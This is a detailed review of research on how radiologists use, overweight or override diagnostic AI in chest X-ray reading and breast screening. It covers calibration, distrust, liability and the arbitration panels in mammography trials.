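Another possible explanation is that missing a disease can lead to a lawsuit, so a radiologist may take a high AI probability seriously but hesitate to rule out a disease based on a low one. In the extreme case, which Agarwal's team call the *max rule*, the radiologist reports the higher of their own probability and the AI's. This would explain why middling AI scores did harm. A radiologist who estimates 0.10 and sees an AI probability of 0.40 would report 0.40, and most such patients turn out not to have the condition.

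However, the max rule can never lower a radiologist's probability. When the AI gave a probability below 0.2, the radiologists revised downwards on average, and their gains were clearest here. The version of the model that ignores overlap also fitted the data better than the max rule.

This test rejects the idea that radiologists never revise downwards. It can't show whether they do so less readily than they revise upwards, because the team's equation gives high and low AI scores the same weight. That question is worth testing separately, since the Danish physicians underweighted only negative AI results. The radiologists in the experiment also faced no risk of a lawsuit, so any effect of liability could be stronger in a hospital.

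### Five experts can be wrong

The most serious objection concerns the reference standard. In about three in ten cases, the experts' average was not statistically distinguishable from 0.5, so a radiologist who disagreed with them in those cases may have been right.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that, with so few definitive tests, no better standard is available for an ordinary mix of patients. The FDA often accepts expert panels when it evaluates medical AI. The team also argues that patients would benefit if diagnoses came closer to what several experienced specialists think, even if the specialists are sometimes wrong.

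The team also repeated its analysis with other standards. In the table, negative numbers again mean smaller errors. For the last two rows, the team replaced the five experts with the other radiologists in the experiment, who had read the same case without AI.

| Reference standard | Radiologists the AI outperformed | Change in error with AI (95% interval) | Change in error with history |
|---|---|---|---|
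| Five experts, average above 50% | 78% | +0.003 (−0.005 to +0.011) | −0.009 |
| Five experts, average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 (−0.009 to +0.007) | −0.011 |
| Five experts' average, not rounded to 0 or 1 | Not applicable | −0.006 (−0.012 to 0.000) | −0.007 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 (−0.001 to +0.015) | −0.004 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 (0.000 to +0.016) | −0.014 |
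| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 (+0.011 to +0.027) | +0.003 |

The main result is fairly secure, because the AI never helped much under any of these standards. The largest improvement was about 3%, when the experts' average wasn't rounded. With other participants as the standard, assistance made radiologists slightly or clearly worse.

It is less certain that the AI was better than most of the radiologists. When their colleagues set the standard, it outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists. This comparison favours the radiologists because they share habits with their colleagues that the software doesn't have. But a panel of five radiologists could share some of those habits too, and the experiment can't show how the AI would compare against confirmed diagnoses. If the AI was no better than the typical radiologist, giving it less than full weight would still be a mistake,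 because the two combined would be more informative than the radiologist alone, but deferring to it would be much harder to justify.

The benefit of clinical history is also less certain than it first appears. The experts who set the standard had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it were more likely to agree with them. The benefit is no longer statistically significant when the analysis is limited to clear cases, and it disappears when the standard comes from radiologists who saw only the X-ray. It also shrinks to almost nothing (−0.002) after the team corrects the radiologists' probabilities. This experiment therefore provides only modest evidence of how much history helps with a diagnosis, though the example of the cough shows that it can.

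### Would better software have helped?

Researchers built CheXpert in 2019 for academic purposes, but Agarwal and colleagues say that commercial products resemble it and that it still outperformed most of the participants. It was more accurate than 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but more accurate than only 43% of them at detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung).

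Newer software might help more. The more accurate system that Seah and colleagues tested did improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. Different cases and conditions could explain some of the difference in results, but a more accurate system may also flag more that a radiologist hasn't already noticed.

The lack of improvement in Agarwal's experiment isn't unique to CheXpert. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial chest X-ray systems. None improved diagnostic accuracy, and false positives increased, although some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per case.

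A stronger objection is that the AI didn't mark the image. A radiologist who sees "airspace opacity, 0.45" can't tell which part of the lung the AI responded to, so they can't easily tell whether it has found something new. A mark would show when the AI was responding to a patch they had already considered, which could reduce double counting. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested a similar idea with radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays from CheXpert's public dataset. Some saw only the AI's probability, while others also saw a heatmap of the areas it was based on, and the paper concludes that the explanation improved performance. Agarwal's experiment had no condition with marks, so it can't show whether they would have changed the result.

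CheXpert's probabilities may also have been too high. In design 1 they averaged about 0.31, but the experts found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. Counting a condition as present whenever the experts' average probability exceeded 30% would add only about six percentage points. The AUC would not show this, because it measures only how well the AI ranks patients.

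A radiologist who took a probability of 0.40 at face value could therefore have become too suspicious without double counting anything. The training may have encouraged radiologists to read the scores this way, since one test question asked whether a score of 80% means that the AI predicts the condition in 80 of 100 cases. Correcting the probabilities before displaying them would be a simple way to find out how much of the harm came from their inaccuracy.

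### Past patients and real effort

The radiologists knew that their answers wouldn't affect anyone's care, so they may have been less careful than usual. To check this, Agarwal's team compared them with the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Both groups disagreed with the experts in 19.4% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because software had to convert the original written reports into yes-or-no answers, but it gives no sign that the participants were careless.

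The team also offered some radiologists in designs 1 and 3 a $120 gift card if their answers came close enough to those of an independent group of radiologists. Those offered the gift card moved about 0.054 towards the AI's probabilities, compared with 0.033 for the others, but became no more accurate. The team found no significant effect of incentives in its overall test, so the extra movement could be chance.

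Neither check can reproduce months of work with the same system. The participants didn't find out which of their patients had a disease, and a radiologist who gets that feedback on enough cases might learn when to trust the AI. The paper suggests learning and further training as subjects for later research. Patients in the experiment also had no earlier X-rays, which in practice often show whether an opacity is new. These limits matter more than any lack of effort, and only studies in working hospitals can remove them.

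### What the team planned in advance

Agarwal (2022) preregistered designs 1 and 3 of the experiment in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*. The main outcomes were the error in reported probabilities and wrong treatment or follow-up recommendations, and the planned analysis included the broad conditions that the AI covered. The team had therefore committed in advance to measuring average accuracy, which AI assistance didn't improve. It recruited 194 radiologists for these two designs instead of the 250 it had hoped for, but the estimates are precise enough that the shortfall matters little.

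Agarwal had registered design 2 five months earlier under the same title. In that entry, the team planned to use the repeated readings to help study automation bias or neglect, so it also intended from the start to examine how much weight radiologists give the AI. But the team acknowledges in the paper that it didn't register how it would estimate the competing models and choose between them. The researchers could have tried other versions of the equation or the statistical test and settled on one that gave a clear answer.

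The robustness checks are somewhat reassuring. The same model fits best across all the conditions the AI covered, and with a statistical method that avoids one of the main technical choices. But these checks use the same radiologists and X-rays, so they can't replace a new experiment with the analysis fixed in advance.

Other researchers can check the calculations because Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) released the data from all 227 radiologists in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the radiologists' responses and also ran a separate experiment, in which the AI gave a recommendation instead of a precise probability. That experiment also found automation neglect, which makes it less likely that the underweighting comes from how Agarwal's team set up its study. The best independent support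 for double counting is the Danish survey on urinary infections, but no one has yet repeated the test with a new group of radiologists.

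## Confidence, experience, distrust and liability as explanations

Agarwal and colleagues inferred from a model that radiologists underweight AI reads and count shared evidence twice, but the model doesn't explain why. Other researchers have asked whether the cause is inexperience, misplaced confidence, distrust of the software or fear of being sued. The evidence on experience and confidence is the most direct, because it compares these traits with how radiologists performed with AI. Much of the evidence on distrust comes from watching radiologists at work and asking for their opinions. The evidence on liability comes from mock jurors and surveys, which can reveal the pressures on radiologists but not how they respond.

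### Experience did not predict who gained

About half of the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment became more accurate with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which ones, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 chest X-ray findings. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave for a finding and the average probability given by experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of seeing the AI's output ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase.

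For 136 radiologists, the team also knew their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these traits predicted who would gain. When the team used all three to split the radiologists into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less, the first improved by 0.07 points and the second by 0.09. Yet the radiologists did differ in how much they gained. When the team sorted them by their actual results, the better half had gained 0.47 points on average and the other half had lost 0.36.

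The sample was varied enough for a fair test. Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024) lists radiologists with 1 to 45 years' experience, including 35 chest specialists and 73 who had used AI tools. The estimates still aren't precise enough to rule out a moderate effect of experience. In the mammography studies, generalists gained more than specialists, but the software used there improved the average reader's accuracy, whereas CheXpert did not.

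Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI didn't reliably gain more from it either. Yu and colleagues show that a study could find otherwise if it used the same readings to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who happens to misread a case the first time will probably do better the second time, with or without AI, so weak readers will seem to benefit from the AI. Measured this way, each extra point of unassisted error in this dataset appeared to add 0.36 points of improvement. When the team measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Comparing specialists with generalists avoids this problem, because a radiologist's training doesn't depend on how they happened to read a particular case.

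The size of the AI's own error was a much better predictor. In the table, a positive number means that radiologists became more accurate.

| Gap between the AI's probability and the experts' | Average improvement with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

AI errors of more than 80 points were rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the top row. Yu and colleagues take the losses as a sign that radiologists struggle to tell accurate AI reads from inaccurate ones. That seems right, but radiologists could have these losses without trusting the AI blindly. In the full experiment, they moved their estimates about 18% of the way towards the AI's probabilities. A radiologist who does this with every AI read will lose about 16 points when the read is 90 points off, and will gain little when it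 is nearly right.

Radiologists improved by 2.7 points when the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too low, and got worse by 2.9 points when it was too high by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental process from this pattern, because the AI's errors vary with the case and with the radiologist's own estimate.

A hospital can't use the AI's error to decide which radiologists should see its output, since nobody knows the error when the radiologist reads the image. The paper suggests testing each radiologist with the software on representative cases before deciding.

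### Overconfidence can cause a wrong override

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) argue that how much people gain from working with AI depends on their ability, beliefs and calibration. Ability is the share of cases someone gets right alone. Beliefs are the probabilities they report, which also determine their confidence. For example, a radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 10% is 90% confident that the patient is healthy.

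*Net confidence* is average confidence minus average accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 80% of the time has a net confidence of +10 points and is overconfident. A negative figure means underconfidence. The calibration score ignores the direction and counts only the size of the gap, with a minus sign so that a higher score is better:

**calibration = −|average confidence − average accuracy|**

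In an invented example, three radiologists each think a patient is probably healthy, then see an AI read that points to disease. For patients who look like this to them, the AI read has a likelihood ratio of 5. Each radiologist applies Bayes' rule to their own estimate and accepts the AI read if disease then seems more likely than not.

| Radiologist | Own estimate of disease | True chance before the AI read | Estimate after the AI read | True chance after the AI read | Response to the AI read |
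|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 30% | 30% | 68% | 68% | Accepts |
| Overconfident | 5% | 30% | 21% | 68% | Overrides |
| Underconfident | 30% | 10% | 68% | 36% | Accepts |

The overconfident radiologist sees the same kind of patient as the calibrated one but is too sure that nothing is wrong and overrides the AI, which would be wrong in 68 of 100 such cases. The underconfident radiologist makes the opposite mistake and accepts an AI read that is wrong in 64 of 100 cases. All three radiologists give the AI read its full weight, so neither error comes from trusting the AI too little or too much.

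Caplin's team tested the idea on 732 people recruited online, who judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. For half of the photographs, about two-thirds of the participants saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, and seeing its estimates raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%. But 68% of those who had the AI's help would have done better by copying its answers.

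Most participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI. Caplin and colleagues also found that more confident people did relatively worse on photographs the AI got right, while less confident people did relatively worse on those it got wrong. But guessing a stranger's age takes no training, and radiologists may judge their own abilities better.

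### Calibration among 227 radiologists

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of Caplin's coauthors, applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. Martin counted any probability above 50% as a diagnosis of disease and checked whether the experts agreed. Averaging across the 15 findings gave 8,500 observations, one for each radiologist-patient pair.

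Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, an average gain of 0.52 percentage points. Agarwal's main analysis found no improvement, but it covered only two broad conditions and measured errors in the probabilities themselves.

Martin then estimated how the gain varied with each radiologist's unassisted accuracy and calibration. He calculated both traits from the radiologist's other cases to avoid the problem that Yu's team had described. The table shows the percentage-point change in the gain for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait.

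| Traits in the analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | Not included |
| Calibration only | Not included | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.685 points less from the AI, with calibration held fixed. Those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more, with accuracy held fixed, a difference almost as large as the average gain.

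Calibration alone doesn't predict how much radiologists gain from AI, because well-calibrated radiologists also tend to be more accurate (the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7). Their calibration helps them use the AI, but their accuracy leaves them less room to improve, and the two effects cancel out. A hospital that picked its best-calibrated radiologists to work with AI would therefore see no extra gain unless it also considered their accuracy.

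These results are only associations, because calibration was not randomly assigned. Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may also be more careful or more used to thinking in probabilities, and either trait could help them use AI.

Imperfect measurement of ability is another possible explanation. If accuracy on a few dozen cases is only a rough guide to a radiologist's ability, some of the effect attributed to calibration may be due to ability, since the two are closely related. Caplin's team could check for this because some of their participants never saw the AI. Calibration didn't predict how well those participants did. Martin had no such comparison group because every radiologist in Agarwal's experiment used the AI.

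The result also depends on the measure. When Martin used net confidence, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, more confident radiologists gained less, but this could be chance (p = 0.121). The results for another standard measure of calibration (p = 0.238) and for cases where radiologists had the patient's history (p = 0.239) could also be chance. But the association was stronger when other participants set the reference standard instead of the five experts. Martin didn't preregister the analysis. He also didn't separate correct AI reads from wrong ones, so his results can't show that overconfident radiologists wrongly overrode AI more often.

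Only an experiment that changes people's confidence can show whether calibration matters in itself. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants made predictions alone and then with an AI system that was 75% accurate. When participants in the calibration group disagreed with the AI, they followed whichever of the two was more confident more often than the others did. Only the calibration group ended up more accurate than the AI. But this group was already 78% accurate before seeing the AI's answer, so better use of the AI may explain only part of its success.

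### Distrust of unexplained output

The best behavioural evidence of distrust is the Danish survey, in which physicians gave a result less weight when they thought it came from AI. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also underweighted the AI, but few of them called it inaccurate when asked. A clinician with no general dislike of AI may also discount an AI read because nothing on the screen explains it.

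Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments at a large American hospital where radiologists used AI to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer or estimate a child's bone age. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement, with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

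Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. Although they were already overstretched, they took the time to work out how each result related to their own findings. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI regularly or accepted its answer without much thought. Unexplained output can therefore lead to both wrong overrides and automation bias. But the study is based on fieldwork in one hospital and can't show how many of the ignored results were correct.

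General distrust doesn't easily explain why radiologists override correct AI reads, because they also readily follow wrong ones. In a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented its results. False positives rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

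If the problem is that the AI gives no reasons, explanations should help, and clinicians say they want them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British nuclear medicine radiologists used a simulated AI system to judge how far lung cancers had spread. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, but that doesn't mean they would use it well.

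The effect on accuracy can be much smaller. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas behind it. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% were wrong. If every change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, the net gain of 0.8 points means that the map changed only about 2 decisions in 100, too few to affect accuracy much.

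In a larger experiment, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. But these workers had no medical training to weigh against the AI's answer, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists who override it. The 2024 experiment described earlier, in which heatmaps helped radiologists find lung lesions, is more relevant.

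Explanations may work only when the clinician can check them. A mark on a lung nodule points the radiologist to something they can judge for themselves. A coloured patch over half the lung shows roughly which area influenced the software's output, but not why that area suggests disease. This could explain why experiments on explanations have had mixed results, though they used different images, tasks and readers, and none tested the idea directly.

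### Whom jurors blame

Radiologists worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither result shows whether worry about liability changes how radiologists read images.

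Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, that tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over missed bleeding in the brain and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

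Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 282 people judged another version of the brain case. The AI always flagged the bleed, but the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. The exact figures for this experiment come from its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

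| How the radiologist missed the brain bleed | Experiment | Mock jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2025 | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 2025 | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears are wrong | 2025 | About 33% |
| The AI found it | 2025 | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, one reading | 2026 | 74.7% |
| The AI found it, two readings | 2026 | 52.9% |

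When a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly identified, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was almost 20 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. The increase was much smaller if the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, even though the patient suffered the same harm. Agreeing with an AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection, and the six-point difference from having no AI could be due to chance.

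In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable for the doctor to reject the advice than to accept it. On a seven-point scale, the physicians' average ratings were 5.31 for rejecting it and 6.03 for accepting it. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the physicians rated the two choices about equally reasonable. The case involved treatment, not imaging, but it suggests that medical experts, like jurors, may judge a doctor harshly for rejecting conventional advice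 from AI.

All the imaging cases involved a missed abnormality. None involved a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. Accepting one usually leads to a needless scan or biopsy and is probably less likely to end in court. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to follow up a positive AI read even if they think it is wrong. If the AI finds nothing, they can still order more tests at little legal risk.

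Liability therefore discourages radiologists from overriding positive AI reads, whether or not the override would be right, but does little to discourage them from overriding negative ones. Grayson Baird, who coauthored the follow-up study, told Penn State that the result for patients is anxiety and extra tests.

This makes fear of lawsuits a poor explanation for why radiologists dismiss correct AI detections, since jurors punish those overrides most. That fear fits Kim's mammography study better, where radiologists recalled many women with harmless lumps whom the software had cleared. But no one could sue the radiologists in that study, so they would have had to be following defensive habits from the clinic. Fear of missing a disease probably doesn't explain why the Danish physicians underweighted negative AI results, because it should have made them underweight negative dipstick results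 too, and it didn't.

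## Screening trials and hospital records: how radiologists ruled on AI findings

Screening trials and hospital records have advantages over reader studies, since disease is as rare as it is in practice and the decisions usually affect patients. But many of the overrides in them have no reference standard. For example, a woman whom radiologists don't recall after screening has no further tests, so nobody finds out straight away whether they were right.

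### Replacing one radiologist with AI in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that included 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the software's score and the regions it had outlined.

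In this paired design, every mammogram has all three reads, so the team could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have found, without assigning women to separate groups. Two radiologists, the hospital's usual practice, found 250 cancers. One radiologist plus the AI found 261, or 4% more (95% CI 0% to 9%). The trial aimed to show only that replacing a radiologist wouldn't reduce detection by more than 15%, and it easily met that aim. The AI alone found 246 cancers, and all three readers together found 269.

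"AI alone" is a slightly misleading label. The AI did the first reading by itself, but two radiologists still decided on recall in a consensus discussion, and all 246 cancers were among the cases they recalled. The totals exclude any cancer that the AI flagged but the radiologists dismissed. The trial therefore shows what the AI adds after radiologists have filtered its findings. Lunit helped fund the trial.

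### Whose flags the panels acted on

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), by the same team, compares what the panels did with flags from different readers. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many cancers the panels found for every 1,000 flagged mammograms.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of the recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
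|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

The panels recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet AI-only flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses and radiologist-only flags to 9. With so few cancers, that difference could be due to chance (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06), but the difference in positive predictive value is much too large to be.

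Two radiologists without the AI jointly flagged almost exactly as many mammograms as the AI and one radiologist did. The panels recalled more of the women flagged by two radiologists, but found nearly seven times as many cancers among those flagged by the AI and one radiologist.

Across all rows, the AI flagged 3,002 mammograms and found 217 of the 235 cancers, while the average radiologist flagged about 2,358 and found 181. A mammogram flagged by the AI was slightly less likely to show cancer, with 72 cancers per 1,000 flags compared with 77 for the radiologist. The AI found more cancers largely because it flagged more women.

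The later analysis covers 54,991 women and 235 cancers, which is 590 fewer women and 34 fewer cancers than in the main paper. The missing women must have had a very high cancer rate, so many of them had probably reported a lump at screening. The main paper had planned a separate analysis without such women.

### What the PPV leaves out

The 22% PPV describes only the women the panels recalled, so it doesn't show whether the panels dismissed too many of the AI's flags. They dismissed 1,800 of the AI-only flags, and those women had no biopsy. The PPV would be 22% whether none of those women had cancer, in which case the panels picked out all 19 cancers, or 19 of them did, in which case the panels missed half.

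A higher PPV also doesn't prove that the panels applied a stricter standard to the AI. Suppose 86 of the AI-only mammograms looked suspicious and the other 1,800 looked normal. A panel that treated all flags alike would recall the 86 and might find cancer in 22% of them. To detect a double standard, researchers would need to know the cancer risk among the least suspicious women the panels recalled, but PPV is an average over all recalls. The trial's team makes a similar point in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggesting that the AI-only mammograms may have contained less obvious signs.

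If the panels had recalled women for AI-only flags as often as for radiologist-only flags, they would have recalled about 267 women instead of 86. Even if none of the extra women had cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, twice the figure for radiologist-only flags. This difference may reflect the quality of the radiologists' flags more than the AI's, since 254 of the 263 women recalled on one radiologist's suspicion didn't have cancer.

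Interval cancers would help show whether the panels had missed more cancers among AI flags than among radiologists' flags, and AuntMinnie reports that the team planned to count them. Swedish women usually return for screening within two years, so the records should have been available by about mid-2024, but no such analysis seems to have appeared. Comparing whole screening programmes can't replace it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that AI-supported screening was no worse on interval cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial, for instance, but a total for each group doesn't show which cancers came from dismissed flags.

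PRAIM, the German study, has the same gap. Its software showed an alert when a radiologist had read a mammogram as normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 2,233 such alerts in 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up could show how many cancers were present in the examinations behind the 1,156 rejected alerts.

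German radiologists in PRAIM acted on AI findings far more readily than the Swedish panels did, but the findings were also rarer and more often right. The alerts appeared in 0.9% of examinations, and radiologists found 91 cancers per 1,000 alerts. In Stockholm, AI-only flags appeared in 3.4% of examinations, and radiologists found 10 cancers per 1,000 flags. The PRAIM radiologists also overrode the AI on some examinations it had tagged as normal, sending 8,032 to a consensus conference and recalling 1,905 of the women. Of those recalled, 20 had cancer, so there were about 94 needless recalls for each correct one.

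### Arbitration with 39 months of follow-up

The Google study from the opening section, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), had the follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD still lacks. It began with 50,000 women whom two London screening centres had examined years earlier, and 45,602 remained after exclusions. Doctors diagnosed 723 cancers during the 39 months of follow-up: 352 that the centres had found at the original screening, 136 interval cancers and 235 found at the next screening round.

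The team compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the two original readers' recorded decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader and replaced the second with Google's software. The team then sent 8,732 cases to arbitration under each centre's usual rules. Pairs drawn from 22 NHS readers decided which women to recall, and they also saw any earlier mammograms. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

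The table gives the number of cancers still marked for recall at each stage, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Found at the time (352) | Interval (136) | Next round (235) | All cancers (723) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm, before arbitration | 352 | 21 | 30 | 403 (55.7%) | 91.3% |
| Human arm, after | 326 | 8 | 13 | 347 (48.0%) | 96.5% |
| AI arm, before arbitration | 349 | 44 | 80 | 473 (65.4%) | 88.2% |
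| AI arm, after | 325 | 12 | 19 | 356 (49.2%) | 96.8% |

The AI arm was ahead by 70 cancers before arbitration but by only 9 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Warren's team set out to show that the AI arm's sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points worse, and both met that margin. A hospital could therefore replace its second reader with this software and expect similar results with about 40% less reading time, even though arbitrations rose by half. But it shouldn't expect to find cancers earlier, which was the AI's main advantage before arbitration.

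The sensitivities look low because the follow-up includes many cancers that no reader could have seen. The human arm's 100% score on 352 cancers was inevitable, because the centres found those cancers when their readers flagged them. More surprisingly, the new panels dismissed 26 of the 352, although the original panels had sent all of them for tests, so arbitration is evidently not very repeatable, with or without AI.

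### Counting the overrides

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion study, measured the AI without arbitration on 115,973 women from five NHS services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. It flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the next-round cancers. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when counting only the cancers that screening had found at the time.

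The AI did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, it recalled more than the human readers did. This fits the software's design, since it can't compare a mammogram with an older one.

From these results, the companion study estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%. The estimate did not account for how an arbitration panel would rule on the AI's flags. In Warren's study, the gain fell from 17% before arbitration to under 3% after it.

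At the two centres that Warren's team studied, the AI alone flagged about 437 of the 723 cancers, or 60.4%. The panels overruled 93 of these correct recalls. They also recalled about 12 women with cancer whom the first reader had flagged but the AI had cleared. Among women with cancer, wrong overrides therefore outnumbered correct ones by nearly eight to one. The override equation puts sensitivity in the AI arm at 60.4 + 1.7 − 12.9 = 49.2%.

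Among women without cancer, by contrast, the panels corrected more errors than they added. The AI flagged 3,124 of these women, and the panels dismissed 2,307 of the false alarms but recalled about 600 women whom the AI had cleared. Specificity rose from 93.0% for the AI alone to 96.8% after the panels' decisions.

Compared with the AI alone, the AI arm spared about 1,700 healthy women a recall but detected 81 fewer cancers, or one fewer for every 21 women spared. Among the AI recalls that the panels overruled, 93 in 2,400 (3.9%) were cancers. A panel that knew this figure could reasonably decline to recall most of those women, because about 30% of the AI recalls that it upheld were cancers. Someone who values early detection very highly might disagree, since ScreenTrustCAD's panels recalled women on one radiologist's suspicion and found cancer in 3.4% of them.

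### Could the panels tell which flags were right?

The 93 overruled cancers comprised 13 that the centres had found at the time, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The panels overruled only about 4% of the AI's correct recalls for cancers that the centres' radiologists had already detected.

The AI had flagged about 105 of the later cancers, and the panels overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. They also overruled 74% of its flags on women who stayed free of cancer, so they seem to have separated future cancers from false alarms about as well as random choice would have.

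The panels also had difficulty telling later cancers from false alarms when human readers raised the flags, dismissing about 59% of the later cancers and 60% of the false alarms. Both shares were lower than in the AI arm, possibly because the panels trusted human readers more. But one of the two centres recalled women without arbitration whenever both readers agreed, and two humans may agree with each other more often than a human agrees with the AI.

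The AI's marks explain some of the dismissals. For 84 of the 93 cancers, the team knew where the tumour was or would later appear. The AI's marks compared with that location as follows:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the panel correctly found nothing wrong at the marked spot. The override counts as wrong only because the woman had a cancer elsewhere. False marks may also have distracted the panels from the correct ones. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women.

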